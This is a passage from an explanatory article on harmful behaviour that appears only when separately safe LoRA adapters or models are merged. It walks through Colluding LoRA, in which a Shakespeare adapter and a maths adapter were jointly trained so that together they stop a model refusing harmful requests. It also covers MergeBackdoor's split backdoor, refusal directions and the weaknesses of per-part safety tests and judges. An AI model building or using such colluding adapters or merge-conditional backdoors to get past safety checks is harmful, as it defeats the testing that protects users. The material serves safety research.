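# Harmful behavior that appears only when individually benign adapters or models are combined

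## What it means to combine adapters and models, and to call a part benign

Developers who need a language model for a special purpose rarely train one from scratch. They download a general model and add changes that other people trained separately, sometimes several at once, such as one for a writing style and another for mathematics or code. Experiments have shown that the model can become unsafe when these changes are combined, even if a tester has checked each one alone and found that the model stays safe.

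*Colluding LoRA* (2026) describes one such experiment. One adapter made a model write like Shakespeare, and another made it better at school mathematics. With only one loaded, the model refused to write a script that sends people unsolicited messages. With both loaded, it wrote the script. The experimenters had trained the pair to have this effect. A tester who tried the adapters one at a time would have passed both.

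### Weight updates and LoRA adapters

A language model's behavior depends on its weights, the billions of numbers with which it transforms its input. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on a smaller set of examples, and it shifts those numbers. Subtract the old weights from the new ones and what remains is the weight update. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, called it a task vector and wrote it as

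τ = θ_ft − θ_pre

where θ_pre stands for the weights before fine-tuning and θ_ft for the weights after it. They found that such an update behaves much like a portable piece of skill. When they fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and then subtracted the resulting update from the original model, the share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%. Addition worked too. A single image model with the updates for two recognition tasks kept, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of two specialized models. Results like these encourage people to expect that good parts make a good whole.

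The base model is the model to which the updates are added. In most safety experiments, its developer has already trained it to refuse harmful requests.

A full weight update is as large as the model itself. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, made it far smaller. They froze the base model and forced the update of each weight matrix W₀ into the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

W = W₀ + ΔW, with ΔW = (α/r) · BA

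If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r is the rank, and the constant α sets the strength of the update. A 4096 by 4096 matrix, a common size in models with seven or eight billion weights, holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 32, B and A hold 131,072 numbers each, for a total of 262,144, or one sixty-fourth of the original. A LoRA adapter is a file of such thin matrices. Hu and colleagues shrank the file for a fine-tuned GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes by using rank 4 and adapting only two of the matrices in each attention layer. Files this small are easy to share, and public repositories now hold a great many.

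### Stacking and merging

Because the base model stays frozen, a user can load two adapters on it at once. This is stacking. For an input x, and leaving out the factor α/r, each adapted layer then computes

W₀x + B₁A₁x + B₂A₂x

which is the same as multiplying x by the single matrix W₀ + ΔW₁ + ΔW₂. The user can also do that addition once and save the result as a new model, which is the simplest form of merging. It is the products that have to be added. Someone who first adds the two B matrices and the two A matrices, and multiplies afterwards, brings in the cross terms B₁A₂ and B₂A₁, which belong to neither adapter.

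Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, define merging as combining the parameters of several networks into one without further training. An ensemble, by contrast, runs the models separately and pools their predictions. Toolkits such as MergeKit let people merge models while knowing little about the underlying methods. The models must share a common starting model. Fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, and each internal unit keeps its role. But two networks that started from different random weights may keep the same feature in different places, so adding their weights can mix unrelated features.

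The general formula gives every part its own multiplier:

θ_merged = θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + … + λₙτₙ

Here θ₀ is the base model, each τ is a weight update, and each λ is a merge coefficient. Stacking amounts to setting every coefficient to 1. Averaging sets each to 1/n, which gives the mean of the fine-tuned models' weights. Other methods edit the updates before adding them. TIES (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023, *TIES-Merging*) keeps only the largest entries of each update (the top 20% in the standard recipe), determines whether the updates on balance push each weight up or down, and averages only the entries that push in that direction. DARE (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023, *Language Models are Super Mario*) deletes a random share p of each update and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p), so that the expected change stays the same.

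These choices can determine whether a merged model is safe. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, altered pairs of models so that merging them would undo their refusals. Their merged Llama 3 model gave harmful answers to 20.0% of the test requests with an overall coefficient of 0.4, and to 81.4% with a coefficient of 1.0. Changing the split between two merged Mistral models from 60/40 to 90/10 lowered the rate of harmful answers from 84.8% to 46.9%. A test result for a merged model therefore applies only to the parts, method and coefficients used.

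### Refusal and how researchers measure it

A model that has only been pretrained to predict text has no particular tendency to refuse requests. Developers add this tendency afterwards by training the model on harmful requests paired with refusals. They also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which they collect human ratings of the model's replies and adjust its weights toward the kind of reply that people rated higher. Refusals depend on the same weights as everything else the model does, so any later update to those weights can disturb them, whatever its purpose.

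To see whether a model still refuses, researchers send it a fixed list of harmful requests and compute

harmful response rate = harmful replies ÷ requests sent

Many papers call this number the attack success rate, while Li and colleagues call it the harmful score. Li and colleagues used AdvBench, a list of 520 requests. *Colluding LoRA* used a held-out part of AdvBench and also HarmBench, whose full test set has 400 requests. A second model, called the judge, usually reads the replies and labels each one as harmful or not.

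A fixed list covers only some kinds of harm. These lists also consist mostly of single written requests, so they reveal little about long conversations or about models that act through tools. Rates from two papers are often not comparable, because they depend on how close the list is to the training data and on how many tries are counted. The Shakespeare and mathematics pair learned its behavior from AdvBench requests, which is probably why its rates on HarmBench were lower. *Mood Matters* (2026), a study of how the phrasing of a request affects refusal, counts a request as a success for the attacker if any one of ten replies is harmful. A model that gives a harmful reply 5% of the time on a single try would have a rate of about 40% on that measure, if the tries were independent.

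Judges also make errors. The oldest method searches a reply for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts any reply without them as compliance. *SoK* (2025), a systematic review of attacks on language models, points out that this measures the form of a reply, so it counts harmless chatter as harmful and misses harmful advice that comes after a disclaimer. Judges that are themselves language models make fewer of these errors, but *HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) found that they overrate replies that agree to help and then offer nothing, even when instructed to treat such replies as harmless. The paper counts a reply as harmful only if it is unsafe, relevant to the request and useful to the person who made it. The best of the nearly 20 metrics and judges it tested scored 0.823 out of 1.

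That finding is directly relevant to merged models. All four harmful replies that *Colluding LoRA* prints for the combined model begin with "Sure, here is". Some clearly go on to provide what was requested, though the printed versions are redacted. The one on escaping the police opens with advice to keep a safe distance and use the mirrors. On Qwen2.5-7B, one judge put the combined model's rate on AdvBench at 100.0% and another at 91.1%. Both rates are very high, but the gap of about nine points suggests how much the choice of judge can matter.

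In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labeled 6,642 replies, and four widely used judges, including both of those from *Colluding LoRA*, matched the human labels only slightly more often than chance. However, the people saw only replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded most plain refusals. The result shows that judges are poor at sorting doubtful cases, but not that they misread "Sorry, I can't help with that." In *Mood Matters*, which used a more ordinary mix of 120 replies, the judge WildGuard agreed with human labels 91.7% of the time. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges spot explicit harm such as violence better than bad advice in regulated fields such as finance, which is a reason for caution with a merged medical or financial model.

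The HarmBench judge needs the request as well as the reply. *SoK* found that the judge's verdicts on the same saved replies shifted by 71 to 87 percentage points depending on whether it was given the attacker's disguised prompt or the original request. This known fault matters less in experiments that send a merged model plain requests, because they have no disguised prompt.

When a part gives short, flat refusals, a near-zero rate is a fairly trustworthy description of its replies to that list. A high rate for a merged model is less trustworthy, and a person can check it by reading a sample of the replies.

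### The five-model comparison

We can define "benign" exactly if we can measure refusal. A part is individually benign if, when used alone, it shows no more harmful behavior than the base model in a stated test. This definition ignores intent, so the Shakespeare adapter counts as individually benign on the tests it passed, even though its makers designed it for use in an attack.

Whether a part counts as benign also depends on the model it is compared with. In experiments by Li and colleagues, the unaltered Llama 3 chat model gave harmful answers to 1.0% of AdvBench requests, and the unaltered Mistral model to 25.0%. A part that matches the Mistral model is benign by comparison but still answers a quarter of the harmful requests. Even if a part refuses all 520 requests, its true rate of harmful answers on requests of the same kind could be as high as about 0.6%, at the usual 95% confidence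 level.

Combination-only harm is harmful behavior that appears in tests of the combined model but not in tests of any of its parts. To establish it and learn where it comes from, researchers need to run the same requests, with the same judge and settings, on five kinds of model.

| Model | Weights | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | W₀ | The model complied before anyone added anything |
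| Part 1 alone | W₀ + ΔW₁ | The first part is harmful by itself |
| Part 2 alone | W₀ + ΔW₂ | The second part is harmful by itself |
| Both parts together | W₀ + ΔW₁ + ΔW₂ | Nothing: this is the model in question |
| Each part with an unrelated part | W₀ + ΔW₁ + ΔWᵤ and W₀ + ΔW₂ + ΔWᵤ | Merging with any partner at all would break refusal |

Experimenters are most tempted to skip the control in the last row. Two stacked updates usually move the weights further from the base model than one does, and any change of that size might weaken refusal. If the control merges also turn harmful, the harm still arises only in combination, but the particular pairing does not explain it. *Colluding LoRA* runs this control by combining each of the two adapters with an ordinary coding adapter, and neither merge produces the sharp rise in harmful replies seen when the two are combined with each other.

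The unrelated part needs to be tested by itself, because even an innocent coding adapter may already have weakened refusal a little. It also has to work and be made for the right base model. Aharon, Glazer and Aharon, in *Audit Before You Merge*, found public adapters that belonged to a different version of the base model, and others whose weight updates were close to zero. Including them inflated the measured interference between adapters by about ten percentage points. In a safety experiment, an adapter that changes almost nothing would be a useless control, because combining it with part 1 would give almost the same model as part 1 alone.

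Li and colleagues used a different control. They merged the original, unaltered versions of their two models and got harmful response rates between 1.9% and 24.0%, compared with 71.9% to 85.4% for the altered versions. This rules out a natural clash between the two originals, but it doesn't show whether one altered model would also produce harmful responses when merged with an ordinary partner. Their set-up also differs from the table in that the base model in their formula is a pretrained model without refusal training, so the unaltered chat models have to serve as the reference for safety.

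### Harmful parts, triggers and combinations

People often use the same words for several different failures of merged models. In the simplest, one part was already harmful before the merge. Li and colleagues cite earlier work on this by Hammoud and colleagues, whose title includes the phrase "one bad model spoils the bunch". Testing each part separately catches this problem because the harmful part fails the test on its own.

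A backdoor is harder to catch because it is hidden behavior that a model shows only when a particular trigger, such as an odd word, appears in its input. *LoRATK* describes an attacker who trains a backdoored adapter once and then merges it with many useful adapters. Each merged adapter keeps both its useful skill and the backdoor. The attacker's adapter has the backdoor before any merge, but it can still pass a test made up of ordinary requests because none of them contains the trigger.

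The kind of combination-only harm that *Colluding LoRA* demonstrates needs no trigger in the input. The user types a plain harmful request, and whether the model answers depends on which adapters are loaded. Some attacks fall between this and a backdoor. *Colluding LoRA* cites MergeBackdoor, a 2025 attack that splits a backdoor across several parts that look harmless separately. Merging the parts assembles the backdoor, which still needs a trigger in the input to activate it. An attack of this type would pass all five rows of the table if the test used only plain requests.

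A person can also combine separate models without changing any weights, by using them one after another. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2025) studies this case, in which a person splits a malicious task into steps and gives each step to the model that handles it best.

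## Why two safe changes to a model can add up to an unsafe one

When a user stacks two adapters, their weight updates add exactly, but their effects on the model's behavior may not, for three reasons. The model may stop refusing harmful requests only past a threshold that the two updates reach together but neither reaches alone. One update can change what the other does, and some merging tools don't compute the sum of the two updates.

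### A breaking point that neither part reaches

A language model scores every word that could come next. Whether it refuses a request depends largely on whether an opening such as "I can't" scores higher than one such as "Sure". The difference between these scores is the refusal margin. The model refuses while the margin is above 0 and complies once it falls below. In an invented example, the base model has a margin of 4 on a harmful request, and each of two changes lowers it by 2.5. Either change alone leaves a margin of 1.5, so the model still refuses. If their effects add, the two changes together bring the margin to -1, and the model complies.

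| Model | Refusal margin | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4 | Refuses |
| Either part alone | 4 − 2.5 = 1.5 | Refuses |
| Both parts, summed | 4 − 2.5 − 2.5 = −1 | Complies |
| Both parts, averaged (coefficients of 0.5) | 4 − 1.25 − 1.25 = 1.5 | Refuses |

The parts in this example do not affect each other. Any two parts that each lower the margin by more than 2, or nine that each lower it by 0.5, would have the same result. A tester who records only whether the model refused would see no difference between the base model and the model with either part added, although each part lowers the margin by more than 60%.

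If the model picks its replies at random according to their scores, and the margin is the log-odds of refusing, then the base model complies with this request about 2% of the time, the model with either part alone 18%, and the summed model 73%. Sending the request fifty times would reveal that each part weakens refusal, but checking only the single most likely reply would not.

Refusal scores can change without any visible change in the reply. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) reworded harmless questions to make a model more inclined to refuse them, then measured how likely it was to produce one fixed refusal sentence. The model still answered 658 of the reworded questions, but the refusal sentence had become more likely for 99.7% of them. A high percentage was expected, because the researchers chose the rewordings to have this effect. But a test of replies alone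 would have recorded no change in any of the 658 cases.

The last row of the table reflects a general rule. If each part lowers the margin in proportion to its coefficient, and the parts do not affect each other, the margin of an averaged model is the average of the parts' margins, so it is positive whenever all of theirs are. If an averaged model complies with a request that every part refuses, an additive loss of margin therefore cannot fully explain it.

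It therefore matters a good deal whether people sum or average. Hugging Face's *Model merging*, a guide to the PEFT library for adapters, recommends starting with every coefficient at 1.0 when merging LoRA adapters with TIES or DARE, and adds that larger values typically work better. For another type of adapter, it recommends coefficients that sum to 1. The merging method also affects how far the merged model moves from the base model. Zhu, Li and Cai (2026) found in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere* that TIES moved models only 40 to 70% as far as plain addition did. If the drop in the invented example's margin were reduced in the same proportion, the margin would end up between 0.5 and 2, and the model would still refuse.

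### When one update changes the effect of the other

Two updates can also do together what neither does even partly alone. To define this, let f be any number that we can measure on a model, such as its refusal margin on one request. Write W for the base model's weights and a and b for the two updates. The interaction term is

I = f(W + a + b) − f(W + a) − f(W + b) + f(W)

It is zero when the effects simply add. For the margins in the table, it is −1 − 1.5 − 1.5 + 4 = 0.

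A standard approximation shows where interaction comes from. Let g be the gradient, which lists the slope of f for each weight, and let H be the Hessian, a table of how much each slope changes when each weight changes. For small updates,

f(W + a) ≈ f(W) + gᵀa + ½aᵀHa

f(W + b) ≈ f(W) + gᵀb + ½bᵀHb

f(W + a + b) ≈ f(W) + gᵀa + gᵀb + ½aᵀHa + ½bᵀHb + aᵀHb

Put these into the definition and everything cancels except the last term:

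I ≈ aᵀHb

Two updates interact when moving the weights along one changes the slope along the other. The slopes themselves don't contribute to the interaction. This approximation becomes less accurate for large updates because higher-order terms start to matter.

A second invented example needs only two weights, u and v, which both start at 0. Suppose the amount of refusal margin that a change costs is

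cost = ½u² + ½v² + 4uv

Part 1 sets u to 1 and part 2 sets v to 1. Each part alone reduces the margin by 0.5, but together they reduce it by 0.5 + 0.5 + 4 = 5, where the 4 comes from the interaction. If the base model again has a margin of 4, each part alone leaves 3.5 and the two together leave −1, as in the first example. But this time, even a tester who measured the margin with each part alone would see only a small drop.

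Halving both coefficients cuts the interaction to a quarter, because it depends on their product. The averaged model in this example would lose 1.25 and keep a margin of 2.75. Averaging does not guarantee refusal, though, because with an interaction of 16 instead of 4, the averaged model would lose 4.25 and comply. *DisTaC* (2025), which expands the loss of a merged model in the same way, notes that the cross term can have either sign. Some pairs should therefore refuse more firmly together than their separate effects would suggest. The study that produced the Shakespeare and mathematics adapters included a map of the pair's loss surface, which bears on how much the pair relied on interaction.

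### How much ordinary updates interact

Zhu and colleagues measured interaction between adapters in Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 language models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. They trained adapters on code, mathematics, general instructions and safe replies, then rescaled the updates to equal length because a large update can mask a small one. For each pair, they predicted the merged model's next-word scores by adding the scores of the two single-adapter models and subtracting those of the base model. They reported the gap between the predicted and actual scores as a share of the merged model's total distance from the base model.

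On code prompts, a code update combined almost perfectly with an update in a random direction, with a gap of about 0.4%. The gap was 2.5% when the code update was combined with a mathematics update and 8.5% when it was combined with a safety update. These percentages understate the size of the shifts because the underlying distance measure grows roughly with the square of the change when changes are small. A gap of 8.5% corresponds to a shift nearly 30% as large as the merged model's whole shift from the base.

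The amount of interaction also depended on the prompt's subject and format. The code and safety adapters interacted more than the code and mathematics adapters by 6.0 percentage points on code prompts and 7.6 on instruction prompts, but by only 0.1 on mathematics prompts. When Zhu and colleagues put 60 public code prompts into the fixed wording that had surrounded every training example, the difference between the two pairs shrank from 6.9 points to 0.3. In a chat format not used in training, it was 12.5 points. A follow-up study found that the difference shrank because the adapters' separate effects became 11 to 35 times larger in wording like that of the training examples, so the interaction was small only relative to those effects. Anyone who tests a merged model only in its training format could miss an interaction that users will encounter in another format.

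The experiment shows that separately trained adapters interact, and that a safety adapter can interact more strongly with a code adapter than a mathematics adapter does. But it measured the scores for one word, not harmful replies. When Zhu and colleagues ran the code that the merged models wrote, they could not tell whether interaction affected its success rate.

The average size of the interaction may not be the best guide to its effects. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) accepts the earlier finding that the cross term within each layer of a merged model is small, but argues that its direction, not its size, causes the interference. *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces* (2026) reports that merging adapters brought back reasoning text the model had been suppressing, and traces the conflict to a few directions in the last six to ten layers. The effect did not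 grow steadily as the merge changed, which is hard to explain by simple addition. If effects only added, a margin would change linearly as the coefficients rose and could cross zero only once.

### Weight disentanglement

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, worked out the condition under which updates leave each other alone, and called it weight disentanglement. Take two tasks whose inputs belong to separate sets, D₁ and D₂. The model is disentangled if its output for any input x has the form

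f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂) = g₁(x; α₁τ₁) + g₂(x; α₂τ₂) + g₀(x)

where g₁ is zero for every input outside D₁, g₂ is zero for every input outside D₂, and g₀ is zero inside both sets. Put simply, each update changes the model's output only on its own task.

The interaction term is then zero. For an input from D₁, the two models that contain τ₁ give the same output as each other, and so do the two that lack it, so the four terms cancel in pairs. For an input outside both sets, all four models output g₀(x).

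A harmful request normally falls outside both sets, since it is neither a poem to imitate nor a sum to solve. If the parts were disentangled, they would leave the refusal margin for such a request at exactly 4, both alone and together. Disentanglement therefore requires more than an absence of interaction. The effects of the parts in the first example add without interacting, but the parts still violate disentanglement because each changes the reply scores for a request unrelated to its task.

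Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested the idea on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They measured how often a merged model's prediction differed from that of the model with only the relevant update. This error was small near the original weights and grew once the coefficients scaling the updates exceeded 1. The best coefficient was usually below 1. The ability to combine updates with little interference came from pretraining, since networks with random weights lacked it. But the error covers only inputs from the two tasks, so a merged language model could have zero error on such a measure and still no longer refuse harmful requests.

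Their work also contains evidence that updates can interfere with each other even when their effects don't interact. They built linearized models, in which the output is a linear function of the weights. The Hessian of the output is therefore zero, and the updates' effects on it add exactly. After merging the updates for eight tasks, a small linearized CLIP model kept 85.4% of its single-task accuracy, compared with 76.5% for the ordinary version. Interaction in the output cannot explain the linearized model's loss of almost 15%. That leaves effects that simply add, as in the margin example, and coefficients too small to apply each skill in full.

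### Orthogonal updates do not guarantee safety

People who merge models often check the angle between two updates. If the updates are orthogonal (at right angles), they seem to occupy separate parts of the model. Two unrelated directions in a space with billions of dimensions are almost always close to orthogonal, so most pairs pass this check.

The check computes aᵀb, but the interaction depends on aᵀHb. In the two-weight example, part 1 is the update (1, 0) and part 2 is (0, 1). These updates are orthogonal, so aᵀb is 0, but their interaction is 4.

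*Model merging with SVD to tie the Knots* (2024) gives an example with a tiny network. It multiplies its input by one weight, replaces any negative result with zero, and multiplies by a second weight. Both weights start at 0. One update, (1, 1), makes the network respond to positive inputs, and another, (−1, 1), makes it respond to negative ones. The two updates are orthogonal, but adding them makes the weights (0, 2), so the network outputs zero for every input and loses both skills.

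Experiments with larger models support the same conclusion. *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging* (2025) kept adapters strictly orthogonal while the model ran, and found that this alone did not separate their meanings, for example an object from a visual style. *PermDoRA* (2026) tested merging methods that account for the geometry of the updates, but they did not substantially reduce interference in the few models and settings it covered. Zhu and colleagues tried to use the updates' angles and other summaries of the weights to predict how new pairs would interact, but failed.

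*Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) argues that keeping updates orthogonal during training promotes disentanglement, and that linearized training works for the same reason, though linearized training can double memory use and take two to three times as long. Orthogonal training may reduce interference on average, but finding that two finished adapters are orthogonal is still weak evidence about whether that particular pair will interfere. Even if two adapters don't interact, their separate effects can add up and exhaust the model's refusal margin.

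### Merging tools that do not add the updates

An adapter's update is the product BA, so the correct average of two adapters is ½(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂). Some tools average the B matrices and the A matrices separately, which gives

½(B₁ + B₂) · ½(A₁ + A₂)

= ¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂) + ¼(B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

The last bracket holds the cross terms. Matrix A picks out features of the input and matrix B turns them into a change in the output, so B₁A₂ produces the first adapter's kind of change in response to the second adapter's features. Testing the adapters separately could not have covered that combination. Larger multipliers can restore the weight of the intended products, but they also increase the cross terms.

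Averaging the A and B matrices separately can even erase an update. Suppose the second adapter is the first with every sign reversed, so that B₂ = −B₁ and A₂ = −A₁. The signs cancel in the product BA, so both adapters change the model in the same way. But their B matrices average to zero, so the merged adapter does nothing.

Whether combining adapters creates cross terms depends on the settings. The current PEFT documentation for the LoRA method of Hu and colleagues lists eleven ways to combine adapters. The default, "svd", combines the products of the adapters' matrices, so it creates no cross terms. It also compresses the result, by default to the highest rank among the adapters. Two adapters of rank 16 can have a sum of rank 32, and the default setting would reduce that to 16 and lose part of it. The option "cat" places the matrices side by side, which keeps the exact sum but makes a larger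 file. The option "linear" creates cross terms because, according to Hugging Face's *PEFT welcomes new merging methods*, the variants without "svd" in their names combine the matrices themselves. The documentation's worked example uses "linear" to merge two adapters with coefficients of 0.7 and 0.3, and it loads the model in a 16-bit number format, which "svd" does not support.

Similarly, AdapterHub's *Merging Adapters* warns that LoRA's A and B matrices depend strongly on each other, and the library lets users either average the matrices separately or merge their products. *LoRA Merging with SVD* found that averaging A and B separately creates cross terms that degrade performance, and that merging the products gives better results.

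These sources cover task performance, not refusal, so they do not show that cross terms have made a model harmful. Cross terms could weaken refusal by accident, but they could just as well spoil a pair of adapters that an attacker designed to work as an exact sum. A tester can rule them out by multiplying out the matrices and comparing the merged update with the intended sum, or by testing the merged file itself.

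### Why refusal may be easy to disturb

Refusal seems to depend on a small part of a model's internal computation. Arditi and colleagues (2024) traced it to a single direction in the model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes from its input. Chat models complied with harmful requests when the researchers removed that direction, and refused harmless ones when they added it.

*RefusalGuard* (Asif and Mohammadi Amiri, 2026) summarizes later work showing that several directions control refusal and together form a cone. Even when two of these directions are orthogonal, altering one can affect how the other works. The number of directions is still small compared with the thousands of dimensions in which they lie.

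A small target of this kind makes it easier for separate updates to pile up. If r is a refusal direction and x is the input to a layer, two stacked adapters push the layer's output along r by

rᵀΔW₁x + rᵀΔW₂x

Within that layer, the pushes add exactly. Two adapters trained for different purposes can both push against r, and each uses up some of the same margin. They can also push in opposite directions and cancel out.

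In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) cite an experiment in which deleting about 3% of a model's weights, chosen for their role in safety, made its safety collapse, while deleting a similar share elsewhere left its capabilities intact. They also offer a theory of why fine-tuning on harmless data so often damages refusal. An update may start out orthogonal to the directions in weight space that safety is sensitive to, but the curvature of the training loss bends its path toward them. The distance moved along those directions grows with the square of training time, and the damage grows with the square of that distance. Early in training, doubling the training time would therefore multiply the damage by sixteen. The proof relies on idealized assumptions, including a base model that is already optimal at every safety skill.

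Springer and colleagues studied one round of fine-tuning, not merging. But if their theory is right that damage grows with the square of the distance the weights move, two merged updates that move the weights in the same sensitive direction do more damage together than the sum of what each does alone. Suppose each update moves the weights a distance p in that direction and does ½λp² of damage, where λ measures the model's sensitivity to changes in that direction. Together they move the weights 2p and do 2λp² of damage, which is twice the sum of their separate damage. The extra λp² is an interaction term.

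Training on harmless data weakens refusal in some cases but not others. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned three chat models on 1,000 ordinary questions and answers. A judge rated the replies to harmful AdvBench requests from 1, a clear refusal, to 5, explicit harmful help. The average ratings stayed between 1.00 and 1.13. They rose to between 2.08 and 2.82 when the training questions were harmless ones that the model had tended to refuse, paired with ordinary helpful answers. An automatic filter had flagged none of the training examples as harmful. Wang and colleagues concluded that the models had learned to stop refusing in general. This happened only when the training changed the models' behavior a lot and the questions shared no simple surface feature that the models could tie the change to.

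In *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found larger effects from plain fine-tuning, their baseline for a method designed to weaken refusal. The safety score of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 94.4% to 88.5% on AdvBench, but from 78.9% to 34.8% on Sorry-Bench, which covers other kinds of request. Qwen2-7B fell from 99.2% to 74.8% on AdvBench. The method designed to weaken refusal also used only harmless questions and answers, and it lowered safety much further on most of the tests.

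The two studies differ in models, training and scoring, so their figures are not directly comparable. But both found that ordinary training did little damage to Llama 3.1 8B's score on AdvBench. A tester who used only AdvBench would pass a version of the model that had lost more than half of its safety score on another list. An adapter or model that tests as benign on one list can therefore have lost much of its safety margin on other requests before it is merged.

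### Removing a safeguard and adding a capability

All the causes described so far can make a model stop refusing without teaching it anything. A general model that can write programs can already write a script that sends unsolicited messages. Only its refusal prevents this, and a combination that pushes the margin below zero removes that refusal. The harm is then limited to what the base model could already do.

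Creating a new ability is harder than crossing a threshold, because it requires many weights to change in a coordinated way, not just a large enough push in roughly the right direction. In one test, Zhou and Rodolà (2026) found in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* that no merge of two nearly orthogonal adapters matched the skill of an adapter trained on both tasks together.

A combination can also weaken refusal and add capability at the same time. One part might improve a model's knowledge of chemistry while another lowers its refusal margin, and the combined model would then give more useful answers to dangerous questions than the base model could. The harmful response rate cannot distinguish this case from a plain loss of refusal, because it measures how often the model complies and not how useful its answers are. A researcher could tell the two cases apart by giving the same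 questions to a version of the base model without refusal training and comparing the quality of the answers.

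## The view that checking parts one by one misses a real class of failure

Public repositories that screen uploads check one file at a time, and a careful developer who downloads two adapters will probably test each separately before using both. Several research groups argue that even thorough checks of this kind cannot establish that the combination is safe. Adding both adapters to the base model gives the weights W₀ + ΔW₁ + ΔW₂, but the separate tests cover only W₀ + ΔW₁ and W₀ + ΔW₂.

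Testing the parts separately can show that the whole is safe only if updates that each leave refusal intact also leave it intact when combined. Merging doesn't guarantee this, because separate losses of refusal margin can add up and updates can interact. *Colluding LoRA* concludes that safety testing has to be done on the assembled model. According to the paper, checks on single adapters catch the openly unsafe ones but don't certify anything about a combination.

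Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) take the same position in *From Purity to Peril*. In their talk slides, they compare two kinds of mixture. Sewage spoils beer, and inspecting the ingredients would reveal the sewage. Mentos and Coke are each harmless, but they foam over when combined. Wang and colleagues note that earlier research on the safety of merging had mostly studied the first kind, in which one ingredient is already harmful.

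Relying on tests of the parts means assuming that if every part passes, the combination will too. A single counterexample disproves that rule, whether it arose by accident or someone built it, so researchers who think these tests miss a real class of failure have built their examples on purpose. Such examples prove that these failures can happen, but not that they arise on their own.

### A backdoor that only the merged model has

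Wang and colleagues presented their attack, MergeBackdoor, at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2025. They trained several models jointly so that a trigger has no effect on any of them alone but changes the behavior of the merged model.

They tested this on vision transformers, which classify images, and on BERT, an older and much smaller language model often used to classify text. They also tested two large language models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Mistral 7B, where the parts were adapters. Six of the 12 datasets contained images and six contained text. The tasks included recognizing handwritten digits, traffic signs and types of land in satellite photographs, and sorting news stories and film reviews. The parts of a merge usually had different jobs. For example, one image model merged a classifier of satellite photographs with a classifier of traffic signs.

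The attack succeeds when an input containing the trigger receives the attacker's chosen label. Each part alone gave that label about as often as random guessing would, while the merged models had a success rate of nearly 1.0. The size of the increase depends on the number of possible labels, since random guessing picks the chosen label 10% of the time when classifying digits and 50% of the time when classifying film reviews as positive or negative.

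Wang and colleagues also compared their models with normally trained ones. On inputs without the trigger, each part was about as accurate as a normal model for the same task, and the merged model was about as accurate as a merge of normal models. A developer who watched only accuracy would have noticed nothing wrong before or after merging.

More importantly, they also tested each part with the trigger. That test would expose an ordinary backdoor, but it found none in any part. The harm therefore appears only in the combination and isn't carried over from a backdoor that one part already had.

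The backdoor worked after simple averaging, after TIES and DARE, and after task arithmetic, which adds updates with merge coefficients. It also worked in merges of more than two models. When Wang and colleagues varied the settings, the backdoor stayed effective wherever the merged model kept its normal performance. A user who adjusts the settings for good performance will therefore tend to preserve the backdoor.

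These results are less informative about refusal. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* that the attack produces wrong labels or fixed outputs, not open-ended harmful replies. They add that it assumes an attacker who controls all of the specialized models.

### Two adapters that stop a model from refusing

*Colluding LoRA* (March 2026) describes a Shakespeare adapter and a mathematics adapter that need no trigger. The experimenters trained them jointly so that the model refuses harmful requests when only one is loaded and complies when both are.

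They repeated the experiment on three chat models: Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 2B. On Qwen2.5 7B, the harmful response rate for AdvBench requests was 0.0% with either adapter alone. With both, it was the 100.0% already mentioned when measured by Llama Guard 3, a model that checks text for safety violations, and 91.1% when measured by HarmBench's classifier. On Llama 3 8B, the pair reached 98.2%.

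The adapters learned from AdvBench requests, so these figures probably overstate how often the combined model would comply with harmful requests in general. Rates were lower on HarmBench, but the contrast between the single adapters and the pair remained, so the loss of refusal extended beyond the kind of request the adapters had learned from.

Standard tests of ability gave little sign of a problem. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, stayed close to the base model's with one adapter or both. The models wrongly refused only 0.4% to 3.0% of harmless requests in every configuration. Each adapter also worked as intended. On Llama 3 8B, the style adapter cut perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, from 15.91 to 5.64 on Shakespearean writing, and the mathematics adapter cut it from 3.49 to 2.03 on school mathematics problems.

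By that measure, the pair kept most of both gains, but in one of the printed examples the style is missing. When a user asks how to make a sandwich, the model with the style adapter alone begins its answer with "Verily", while the model with both adapters gives five plain modern sentences. Someone who had installed the adapter for its style might have noticed the loss.

*Colluding LoRA* also contains the map of the pair's loss surface mentioned earlier, which helps to show whether the two updates merely add up or interact. The experimenters multiplied each update by a number of its own and examined the models

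W₀ + s₁ΔW₁ + s₂ΔW₂

The base model sits at (0, 0), the single adapters at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the pair at (1, 1). At each point the experimenters measured the refusal loss, which is low when the model is likely to refuse a harmful request and high when it is not. With either adapter alone, the refusal loss was about as low as in the base model. With both, it was high. If L stands for this loss, the interaction term defined earlier becomes

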